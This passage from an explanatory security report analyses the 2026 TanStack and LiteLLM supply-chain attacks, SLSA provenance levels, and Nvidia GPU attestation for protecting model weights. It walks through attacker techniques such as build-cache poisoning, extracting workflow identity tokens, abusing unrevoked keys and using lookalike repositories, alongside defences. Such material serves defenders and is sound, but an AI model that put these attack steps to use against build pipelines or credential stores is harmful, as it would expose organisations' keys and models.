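Anyone who obtains the identity token while it is valid can get a certificate in the workflow's name. The TanStack attackers extracted one, although GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said the credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused" and npm's *Trusted publishers* also said they could not be extracted.

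### The three SLSA build levels

The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) has three levels for build provenance. The table follows the definitions in SLSA's *Build*.

| Level | What it requires | Guarantee it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Helps to catch mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
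| 3 | A build service that isolates builds from each other and from the signing secrets | Protects against tampering during the build |

Level 2 helps against an impostor who uploads a package with a misleading name, because the impostor cannot produce provenance from the genuine repository. But according to SLSA, an attack on the provenance itself "may be easy to perform" at this level. At level 3, such an attack should require exploiting a flaw that is beyond most attackers' abilities.

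Two of the level 3 requirements in the SLSA specification are directly relevant to the TanStack attack. One build must not be able to "inject false entries into a build cache used by another build". A build cache stores files, such as downloaded packages, to speed up later builds. A build must also not be able to "access any secrets of the build platform, such as the provenance signing key".

### Six minutes on 11 May

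TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley wrote on the day of the attack, allows a fairly exact reconstruction (all times are UTC):

1. An outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code. A workflow that measures the size of packages ran the proposed code automatically, without waiting for a maintainer's approval.
2. The code put altered files into the project's shared cache at 11:29. Two minutes later, the attacker removed the visible changes and closed the proposal.
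3. At 19:15, a maintainer accepted a legitimate change from someone else, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files from the cache, and the attacker's code ran.
4. That code took the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm.

A second legitimate change started the release workflow again a minute later, with the same result. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attackers published 84 malicious versions between about 19:20 and 19:26, two for each of 42 packages.

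The attackers did not steal a stored npm token or change the release workflow. The workflow skipped TanStack's own publishing step because the project's tests had failed. Trusted publishing restricted the attackers a little, since they had to wait almost eight hours for the maintainers to start a release. With a stolen long-lived token, they could have published at any time.

None of the techniques was new. GitHub had warned for years about the unsafe way of running outsiders' code, a researcher had described the cache attack in 2024, and attackers had taken secrets from the memory of GitHub's build machines in March 2025.

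Outside researchers publicly reported the malicious packages at about 19:50. The maintainers could not remove most of them, because npm does not let a project remove a package that other packages depend on. They had to ask npm's security team to remove them, which left the malicious versions available for longer.

### The spread to Mistral's Python package

The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It searched the computer for SSH keys and for credentials to GitHub, npm, Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. At a machine learning company, credentials like these can give an attacker access to training data and model weights. The malware then looked for other npm packages that the victim maintained, and it published infected versions of them.

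Kurmi (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, attributed the attack to a group called TeamPCP and identified the malware as a new version of the group's Mini Shai-Hulud worm. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages in this wave. One downstream victim, the monitoring company Grafana Labs, faced a ransom demand. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

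Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, was another victim. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to an affected developer's device and found no effect on its infrastructure. Early on 12 May, someone uploaded a malicious version (2.4.6) of the Python library that customers use to reach Mistral's models to PyPI, where it was available for between two and four hours. Importing the library on a Linux machine started a hidden process that collected credentials. Malicious versions of Mistral's npm packages also appeared, but they did not work because a file was missing. LiteLLM, a program that connects to many companies' models, was not affected because it calls Mistral's service without using the library, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*.

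The Python release would have been much easier to recognise as fake than the TanStack packages. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that Mistral's repository had no version 2.4.6 and no record of a workflow that built it. Mistral normally used trusted publishing, but this upload bypassed it. The attackers probably used an ordinary PyPI token, which PyPI still accepts from projects that use trusted publishing. A project that adopts trusted publishing therefore needs to revoke its old tokens. npm has a setting that blocks token-based publishing for a package.

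### Level 2 or level 3

Kurmi wrote that the TanStack packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations", and Snyk also called the attestations level 3. If that were right, the attack would have defeated the highest build level that SLSA defines.

The SLSA project disagreed, explaining in its analysis of the attack that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. The signatures were valid, but the build service lacked the isolation that level 3 requires. One workflow could contaminate another's cache, and code running in a build could access the identity used to sign the provenance.

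SLSA is right that the packages were not level 3, as some reports called them. It had drawn the distinction three years before the attack, when *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (2023) described npm's provenance as level 2 and announced a separate builder for projects that wanted level 3. SLSA also claims that a level 3 service would have prevented the attack. It has an interest in defending its highest level, and the claim is partly true by definition, because level 3 forbids this kind of cache contamination.

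A valid signature does not establish a package's level by itself. Under the specification, customers keep a list of the builders they recognise and the highest level to which they trust each one. They check which builder signed the provenance and find that builder on the list. A customer can trust a builder only to level 2 even if the builder describes itself as level 3.

GitHub says projects can reach level 3 by generating provenance in a reusable workflow, a shared build process that many projects call instead of writing their own. According to SLSA, customers then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. The workflow would also have to avoid loading files from a cache that outsiders can change, or it could sign accurate provenance for a contaminated package.

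### Six defences against the facts

The table shows how six defences would have fared against the two sets of malicious packages.

| Defence | TanStack's npm packages | Mistral's Python release |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a valid signature exists | Packages pass | Probably fails, as no known build workflow produced it |
| Check for the expected source and builder | Packages pass | Fails |
| Isolated builds | Block the contaminated cache | No effect, because the upload bypassed the build |
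| Source review records | Packages pass | Fails, because there is no matching source |
| Independent rebuilding | Produces a different package | Impossible, because there is no matching source |
| Alerts on packages published by failed runs | Trigger twice | No effect, because there was no run |

Checking the source and builder would not have helped TanStack's users, even though it is much stricter than checking for any valid signature. The malicious packages' provenance named the correct repository, branch, workflow and builder because the attackers had used all of them.

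Isolated builds would have stopped the attack before the release workflow ran any malicious code. They would not help if an attacker took over a maintainer's account and added malicious code to the repository, because the build service would build the package from that code.

SLSA's source track, which it added in version 1.2 of its specification, addresses that second kind of attack. It has four levels of its own:

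- Level 1 requires a version control system, which stores each version of the source.
- Level 2 adds a permanent history and signed records of who made each change.
- Level 3 adds rules that the system enforces continuously, such as required tests.
- Level 4 requires two trusted people to review every change.

Even level 4 records would probably have looked normal for the TanStack releases, because the attackers' code never entered the main branch and the two changes that started the releases were legitimate. Reviewers might have noticed the unsafe workflow when someone first added it, but the records show that a review took place without showing whether the reviewers understood the danger.

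Independently rebuilding the packages would have exposed the malware. A rebuild from the same source on separate machines would not have loaded TanStack's contaminated cache, so the rebuilt package would not have contained the malware. Comparing the two packages automatically works best with reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces an identical file. Because the malware ran during installation, customers would also have had to wait for the comparison before installing, or install the rebuilt copy instead.

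An alert on failed runs could have flagged the attack within seconds of the first publication. The first run ended in failure eight seconds after its packages reached npm, and more than five minutes before the second batch appeared. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. However, the alert would have worked only because the attackers made the mistake of breaking the project's tests. Linsley wrote that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

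Even without that mistake, monitoring the transparency log might have helped. Sigstore's *Security model* states that long-term trust in the log requires somebody to monitor it. Dozens of new entries under TanStack's identity when no publishing step had run would have been suspicious, whether or not the tests passed.

An easier defence for customers was to install only versions that were at least three days old, which would have avoided both the TanStack packages and Mistral's Python release. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing a package update, except for security fixes. Waiting works as long as someone examines new packages in the meantime, as several security firms do.

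### Changes after the attack

GitHub has since closed much of the route the attackers used. On 18 June 2026, it released a version of its standard tool for fetching source code that refuses common unsafe ways of running outsiders' code (GitHub, 2026). Eight days later, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows that outsiders can start can no longer write to the main branch's shared cache. TanStack also removed the unsafe trigger and turned off its caches, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*.

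Two other changes would help even if attackers found another way into a release workflow. With staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, so a stolen workflow identity is not enough to release a package. Since September, maintainers can approve a version only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Staged publishing is optional, however, so many packages may still lack it.

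GitHub also announced that version 12 of npm's installation tool would stop packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows them. The change would have blocked the way the TanStack malware started, but it would not have protected users of Mistral's Python library, where the malware ran only when a program imported the library.

### Signed drivers and hypervisor images

The same weakness can affect a GPU driver or a hypervisor. Suppose an attacker contaminates the cache of the service that builds a hypervisor. The service includes the attacker's code in the image, and the maker signs the image and publishes its hash as a reference value. A server that starts this image will pass measured boot and attestation because the measurement matches the reference value.

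SLSA cites an earlier attack on SolarWinds, a large company that makes network management software. The attackers' implant on the company's build platform added malicious code during each build.

SLSA also applies to firmware and other system software, so a driver's maker could publish provenance for each release. For a closed-source driver, provenance would help customers less than it does for an open-source npm package, because there is no public repository to compare it with. SLSA advises customers of closed-source vendors to look for credible evidence, put the requirements into contracts or ask for an outside audit. It offers no solution for closed software whose maker is malicious.

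| Defence | What a tenant could do for a closed driver or hypervisor |
|---|---|
| Valid signature | Check a driver it installs itself; for the hypervisor, rely on the provider |
| Expected source and builder | Check the builder if the maker publishes provenance; the source stays private |
| Isolated builds | Ask for an audit of the maker's build service |
| Source review records | Rely on the maker or its auditor |
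| Independent rebuilding | Impossible without the source code |
| Alerts on failed runs | Only the maker can see the runs |

An OCP SAFE report could help in one situation, where a security firm reviews a clean version of some firmware and an attacker contaminates a later build. The new build's hash would not appear in the report, so the provider could refuse to install it until someone had reviewed it.

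Delaying updates is worse for drivers than for most packages, because a provider that postpones a security update leaves its tenants exposed to publicly disclosed flaws.

A hostile hypervisor could also alter a build without changing the source, the workflow or the cache. SLSA's *Build Env Track Basics* describes a draft track that would extend provenance to the system image a build runs on and the computing platform underneath. A customer could then check the builder's machine much as a tenant checks a rented server.

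## LiteLLM: two malicious releases in one year

The TanStack attackers reached a release workflow from outside, through a proposed code change. In October 2026, an attacker used LiteLLM engineers' credentials to run the project's release process. LiteLLM is a program that connects applications to many companies' language models. Its team had rebuilt the release process seven months earlier, after a first attack in March.

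### Why attackers want a gateway

A company may run its own language model on a rented server and also use models from outside providers, each with its own request format. LiteLLM accepts requests in OpenAI's format and translates them for more than 100 models. Developers can use it as a Python library or run it as a gateway, a server that handles all of a company's requests to models. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that 36% of cloud environments contain LiteLLM, based on Wiz's own data.

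The gateway keeps a valid key for each provider in a database. Applications can use separate keys that work only at the gateway, so the company has fewer copies of its provider keys to protect. But an attacker who takes over the gateway can get all the provider keys. Administrators control the gateway with a master key, which in some installations also encrypts the stored credentials, according to LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key*.

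Microsoft (2026) described an attack on an exposed LiteLLM gateway. The intruders, who had probably broken in through known flaws in LiteLLM, collected the gateway's secrets, copied data from its database and installed a cryptocurrency miner. A malicious release can also reach gateways on private networks, because the customer installs it.

### March 2026: from a security scanner to a PyPI token

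The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. On 19 March, TeamPCP, which Kurmi later blamed for the TanStack attack, used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows. A project can move a tag to different code, so users who had chosen an older version by its tag also received malicious code.

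JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* points out that LiteLLM scanned its code with Trivy and that its script always installed the newest version of the scanner. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives two further causes. LiteLLM kept its publishing credentials in environment variables, which are settings that programs in the same environment can read, and all its build steps shared one environment. Trivy could therefore read the token for publishing to PyPI, although it had no reason to publish anything.

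TeamPCP used the token to upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway module, while 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the code also ran alongside programs that never used LiteLLM. Both versions collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets from the machine.

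The added file also led to the attack's discovery. Its malicious code started a new Python process, which read the file again and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how a developer traced such a crash to LiteLLM and published his findings, which reached several programmers' forums within an hour.

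According to LiteLLM, PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* puts the quarantine at about 11:25, which would make the delay 46 minutes. A copy of the article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC gives 46,996 direct downloads in that time.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because LiteLLM built it from a fixed list of dependencies and did not use the packages on PyPI. Customers who built their own containers during those minutes without specifying a version could have received the malware.

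### How many organisations lost data

In August the security firm Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack. It contained 433,909 files, and Hudson Rock linked 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated from a separate dataset of about 434,000 stolen files that the attack had exposed close to 2,500 organisations.

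The two estimates are similar but count different things. Hudson Rock's figure may be too high because one organisation can own several domains. It may also be too low because many of the files contain passwords and keys but nothing that identifies their owner. CloudSEK stressed that its figure measures exposure and does not prove that anyone broke into those organisations.

ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* gives a much larger figure of 434,000 potentially exposed build pipelines (the automated processes that test and release software). That is almost exactly the number of stolen files. One pipeline can produce many files over repeated runs, so the number of separate pipelines is probably far lower.

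### The rebuilt release process

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its credentials and published version 1.83.0 from a new build system on 30 March. Dholakia and Jaff had announced some of the changes in their post, and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes others that were in place by October:

- Tests, security scans and publishing run in separate environments, so a malicious scanner should no longer be able to read publishing credentials.
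- Trusted publishing replaced the stored PyPI token.
- LiteLLM can no longer move the version tags on its container images.
- LiteLLM signs the images.
- Only an account tied to a particular office laptop could publish a release.

LiteLLM also began to specify exact versions of its own build tools and planned to wait before upgrading them. These were sensible responses to the March attack, and some addressed more than that attack.

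### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's first updates on the October attack suggested that GitHub tokens had leaked through log files, and several news reports repeated this. On 23 October the company published a root-cause analysis that replaced those updates. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes it at length, and the attack went as follows:

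1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to a deployment of the company's experimental Agent Platform. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and take a GitHub token from it. The platform used this token to propose code changes, but it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository.
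3. The attacker used this access to run workflows that collected secrets, and so obtained the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.
4. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed its release rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. It wanted to deliver bug fixes to customers daily, according to IT-Administrator.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

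LiteLLM keeps its source code in the GitHub repository BerriAI/litellm. The attacker had altered the workflow to fetch code from a lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm, with a hyphen. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0.

The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). It received about 49,000 downloads, close to the March figure, although it was available more than twice as long. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because one build system can download a package many times.

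This time the official container images were malicious too. On Docker Hub, a public collection of container images, the "latest" tag and two others that follow new releases pointed to the malicious image from 11:46 until 14:20. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of publication, so the package stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after the first detection.

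The malware again ran whenever Python started. It also searched for the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude and tried to read the provider credentials in the gateway's database. The security firm Socket cautioned that this code shows what the attacker wanted but does not prove that any particular gateway lost its credentials.

### The same controls in March and October

| Control | March | October |
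|---|---|---|
| Separate build steps | Missing, so the scanner could read the PyPI token | Present, but the attacker ran the publishing step |
| PyPI credentials | Stored token, which TeamPCP stole | Trusted publishing, which accepted LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Release approval | Irrelevant, because TeamPCP uploaded directly to PyPI | Any two engineers, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens |
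| Fixed image tags | Not yet in use | No protection for "latest", which has to move |
| Signed images | Not yet in use | Malicious image had a valid signature |
| Revoking exposed keys | LiteLLM replaced its credentials after the attack | LiteLLM missed the master key |

Separate build steps and trusted publishing would probably have stopped the March attack, because there would have been no PyPI token for the scanner to steal. They gave little protection in October, when the attacker could run the release process as a member of staff.

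The laptop rule was the control most likely to have stopped the October release, because stealing a token doesn't give an attacker the laptop. It might still have failed, because an owner might have been able to remove the approval rule. According to IT-Administrator, the attacker had already used the owner's token to turn off the protection on LiteLLM's code branches. Revoking one key in May would have closed this route.

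### Would checking the source repository have helped?

Help Net Security reports that the build records for the October container image listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. If a customer's software had accepted only images whose records listed BerriAI/litellm, it would have rejected the malicious image, even though a person might easily overlook the hyphen.

The check LiteLLM recommended after the March attack was weaker. It verified an image's signature against LiteLLM's public key, and the October image passed because the genuine pipeline had signed it.

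The stricter check would have worked only because the attacker used a lookalike repository. With an owner's access, the attacker could have put the malicious code in the real repository, though someone would have been more likely to notice. The build record would then have been accurate, and the customer would have accepted the image. If the altered workflow wrote the record itself, the attacker might also have been able to enter the real repository's name.

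The report of the lookalike name concerns the container image, and the same rule may not have worked at all for the Python package. Trusted publishing identifies the workflow that publishes a package, and LiteLLM's releases had run through a separate private repository since the March attack. A provenance record based on that identity would probably name the release repository, whatever source code the workflow had fetched. Customers who insisted on BerriAI/litellm would then have rejected LiteLLM's genuine releases along with the malware, and those who accepted the release repository instead would have installed the malware.

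LiteLLM's newer image signatures leave a similar gap. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with the kind of short-lived certificate that Sigstore issues. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the verification command from LiteLLM's December release notes. The command requires a certificate for BerriAI's release workflow but does not specify the source repository. An attacker who altered that workflow again could probably produce images that pass verification.

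Comparing the package with its source code would have been a better test in both attacks. In October the attacker added three files to the package that were missing from the official source for version 1.107.0, and in March LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main branch. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, warns about this kind of mismatch. LiteLLM made this comparison after the March attack to confirm that its older releases were clean, but few customers are likely to do it before every installation.

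### Fixed versions and delayed upgrades

Customers could have avoided both attacks, without examining any build record, by pinning LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 in March or 1.106.2 in October. Pinning means specifying the exact version to install. It has to cover indirect dependencies too, since some customers received LiteLLM in March only because another package required it. For a container, the customer should pin the image's hash instead of a tag. The "latest" tag moved to the malicious image in October, and the Trivy attack showed that attackers can sometimes move version tags too.

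But a pinned version gets no security fixes. Version 1.82.6, the last clean release before the March attack, contains CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in how the gateway checks its keys. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7. Penligent cites the security firm Sysdig, which observed database attacks aimed at LiteLLM's stored provider credentials. A customer who stayed on 1.82.6 to avoid another malicious release would therefore have been running a gateway with a publicly known flaw.

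Waiting before each upgrade is a reasonable compromise. PyPI removed access to both sets of packages in less than two hours, so even a one-day delay would have been enough to avoid them. But waiting also delays urgent fixes. LiteLLM argues that attackers with AI agents can turn a public fix into a working attack before customers have had time to upgrade. On 12 November it opened a private registry where it will release fixes for the most severe flaws before making them public. It is sensible for everyone else to skip the waiting period when a release fixes a serious flaw in a feature they use, preferably after someone has compared the package with its source.

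### Narrow credentials and key rotation

Pinning and delays reduce the chance of installing malware, while narrow credentials limit what a thief can do afterwards. In October, Wiz saw the attacker start testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the theft, to find out which AI models the credentials gave access to on Amazon Bedrock. In a few cases the attacker also listed the victim's user accounts and access keys.

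If a gateway's AWS credential allowed only calls to two models, a thief could still run up a bill but could not list accounts or read training data. If the credential also expired after an hour, it would have been useless by the time this attacker tested it. A faster attacker could have used it, though, and malware that stayed on the machine could have stolen its replacement. A gateway needs credentials for the models it serves, so some loss is unavoidable if an attacker takes it over.

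Removing LiteLLM does not disable a key that someone has already copied, so customers who installed a malicious version also had to rotate their credentials (replace each one and disable the old one). Hudson Rock's archive surfaced almost five months after the March theft, and any key in it that its owner had not rotated could still have worked.

The order of cleaning the machine and replacing the keys also matters, because the October malware ran whenever Python started, even if someone started Python only to check for it. A customer who put new keys on the machine before cleaning it could have lost those too. LiteLLM advised deleting the malicious files without starting Python, preferably rebuilding the whole environment, and only then replacing the keys.

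The customer has to replace each provider key through the provider that issued it. Changing the gateway's master key does not disable stolen provider keys, because a thief can use them without going through the gateway. In installations where the master key encrypts the stored credentials, changing it carelessly can also make them unreadable and cut the customer off from its models.

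## How an Nvidia GPU proves its identity and configuration

A model's decryption key is another credential that an intruder can copy. The company in the opening example can store its model encrypted and keep the key on its own key server. Before releasing the key, the company needs evidence that the rented machine will keep the decrypted weights away from the provider. Recent Nvidia GPUs can supply part of that evidence, and the machine's CPU has to supply the rest.

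### Extending a confidential virtual machine to a GPU

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines and keep the hypervisor and devices, including GPUs, out of their encrypted memory. A GPU therefore cannot read the model's weights directly from that memory.

Nvidia introduced its method for proving a GPU's identity and configuration with the Hopper generation. The method works only together with a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia has published little more than an outline of the design. Much of the public detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructed the design by intercepting traffic between the driver and an H100, a Hopper GPU.

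When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first firmware before running it, and that firmware checks the next. The GPU then closes most of the routes by which the host could read or change its settings. Gu and colleagues tested these restrictions by reading about 4.2 million register locations. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what all of those 1,042 locations do. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the BMC also loses access to everything except basic information about the card's health.

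Next, the driver in the virtual machine and the GPU set up encryption using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. They each compute the same secret without sending it over the connection between them. From this secret they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100. Weights then reach the GPU in three steps:

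1. The virtual machine encrypts a block of weights in its private memory.
2. It puts the encrypted block in a bounce buffer, an area of unprotected memory that the GPU can read.
3. The GPU fetches the block, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

A hostile network card could still write to the bounce buffer, but the GPU would reject the altered block. Replaying an old block would fail too, because both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption.

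The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU. On an H100, the memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections to read it directly. NVIDIA does not claim that its design stops an attacker who can do that, or that it prevents a provider from switching the machine off.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Many models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. On Hopper servers, a mode called Protected PCIe can assign all eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted to keep it fast. No other tenant shares those GPUs, though someone who attached instruments to the links could read the data. Blackwell, the GPU generation in the DGX B200, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

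Blackwell's design also lets the GPU access a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted connection, which would make bounce buffers unnecessary. The processor, GPU and system software must all support this. Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both generations. For the newer Rubin generation, NVIDIA promises protection across a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in *Confidential AI Solutions*.

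### Five certificates and a signed report

NVIDIA builds a secret device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, much as DICE does. The device identity key has its own certificate and signs one for the attestation key. Three more certificates, for the factory's signing authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority, complete the chain.

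Attestation of a single GPU is the same on Blackwell as on Hopper, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. It goes as follows:

1. The verifier collects two certificates from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a dishonest driver could supply a false root.
2. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
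3. It generates a 32-byte nonce, which the driver passes to the GPU in an SPDM request for measurements.
4. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records, and details that identify the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). It signs the report with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and nonce, then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and VBIOS. They come in signed files, whose certificates it also checks.
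6. It compares the measurements with the reference values and rejects the GPU if any of them differ.

Customers can use NVIDIA's online verifier or run one themselves. A local verifier still needs reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA. Organisations that cannot contact NVIDIA during each check can store this data on their own premises, but NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* requires an agreement with the company.

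The revocation check matters because a GPU's certificates can remain valid for thousands of years. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for two Blackwell GPUs, the GPU certificates expire on 31 December 9999. If someone extracted such a GPU's key, a verifier that skipped the revocation check would accept the thief's reports indefinitely.

### Releasing the model's decryption key

The key server needs a report from the processor as well as a valid GPU report before it releases the key, because a genuine GPU could be attached to an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory the provider can read.

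Intel's attestation service can check the processor's evidence itself, forward the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verifier, and return one signed result containing both sets of findings. If NVIDIA's verifier is unavailable, the customer gets no result and the model cannot start, unless Intel's service uses a local verifier.

The company could release its key like this:

1. The confidential virtual machine starts, and the processor records measurements of its software.
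2. Software in the machine creates a new pair of keys. It requests a processor report that includes the key server's nonce and a hash of the new public key.
3. The same software collects the GPU's report.
4. The key server has both reports verified and compares the results with the company's policy, which might specify an approved system image, a GPU model, a minimum driver version and disabled debugging.
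5. If everything passes, the key server encrypts the model's decryption key with the new public key. Only that virtual machine can read it.
6. The machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

The key is released only if both the processor and the GPU pass. These checks normally happen once, at start-up, so they do not slow down individual queries.

An administrator may still be able to get the decryption key. Many companies manage their containers with Kubernetes, and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command shell inside a confidential virtual machine. Their system therefore checks the application too. Part of the machine's operating system hashes the running program, and a separate service releases the key only if the hash is on the customer's list. The system also disables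 memory dumps so that the administrator cannot copy the key from the program's memory. This protection depends on the operating system resisting someone who already has full rights inside it, which is difficult.

### A driver that fails, and one that passes

Suppose the company's system image contains NVIDIA driver 550.90.07 and the provider assigns it an H100 with repaired memory. NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently turn off a faulty memory channel so that the GPU can stay in use. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and an NVIDIA advisory explains that drivers before 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate. The verifier would see this:

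| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| GPU's certificate chain | Valid, nothing revoked |
| Nonce | Matches |
| Signature on the report | Valid |
| Reference values for driver 550.90.07 | Found, with a valid signature |
| Measurements against reference values | Fail |
| Overall result | False |

The key server does not release the key. It has verified that the report came from a genuine GPU, but the mismatch alone does not show whether someone tampered with the GPU or the driver is out of date. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends resetting the GPU, reloading the driver and trying again, then taking the GPU out of use if the mismatch persists. A reset would not help here, and the company needs to put a newer driver in its image and repeat the whole process. It should not assume the alarm is false and release the key by hand, because altered firmware could produce the same result.

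An outdated driver can also pass, because its signature and reference values stay valid after researchers find flaws in it. In Intel's sample result from June 2026, both GPUs pass with driver 590.48.01, which is older than the fixes NVIDIA announced that May. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate for a driver's reference values, and verifiers will then reject that driver. Until it does, customers have to set their own minimum version. The verifier's result includes the version number, but an example policy in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* checks only the device type and the measurement result. A company that copied this policy would accept any driver whose reference values were still valid.

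### What the customer still has to trust

NVIDIA certifies the GPU, writes its firmware, publishes the reference values and decides what to revoke. It often runs the verifier too. Anyone who gained control of NVIDIA's signing keys could certify a fake GPU or approve malicious firmware. A verifier run by another company would reduce the risk of a dishonest result, but it would still use NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

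Customers cannot inspect most of what they are approving. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver, but the GPU's firmware and much of the software that runs programs on it are closed source. Entries in the reference files can have names like "Measurement_1", so a customer may not know which component a hash corresponds to.

The customer has to trust Intel or AMD in the same way for the processor. Someone who rents a Hopper or Blackwell GPU with an Intel processor depends on both Nvidia and Intel, and a failure by either can expose the weights.

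The connection between the two reports is another weak point. Intel's service receives separate evidence from the processor and the GPU, and a shared nonce would not show that both reports come from the same server. The software in the virtual machine connects the reports by setting up the encrypted session with the GPU and requesting its report. The customer can rely on this software because the processor has measured it. An attacker who could forge the processor's report could combine it with a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere and receive the model's key on an unprotected machine.

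### Leaks that researchers found in 2025

Gu and colleagues also examined the traffic between a confidential virtual machine and an H100, looking for anything a hostile host could read or change. They ran modified versions of NVIDIA's open-source drivers and inspected the unprotected memory used for transfers.

| Traffic | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted, but message headers and queue positions readable; changing them might repeat, reorder or drop commands |
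| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents encrypted, but timing may reveal the size of large transfers |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents encrypted, but the host can see when a new report arrives |
| Setting up memory shared by processor and GPU | Commands signed but readable; queue positions and progress signals unprotected |
| Erasing GPU memory | Commands signed but readable; the host could alter the signal that the erasure has finished |
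| Weights, user data and GPU programs | Protection not confirmed, because the software is closed |

The researchers did not extract any weights or user data, and they reported the problems to NVIDIA. The leaks mostly concern the timing and order of operations. The researchers recommend encrypting the exposed headers and signals and making the timing less revealing.

The researchers' least certain result is how NVIDIA's CUDA software protects weights, the most valuable data, on their way to the GPU. They could only infer this because the software is closed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, later monitored the decryption function while moving 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to a confidential virtual machine, and counted 8.44 gibibytes passing through it. This is good evidence that the software encrypts large transfers, but it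 does not establish that every smaller message is protected.

### How much speed the protection costs

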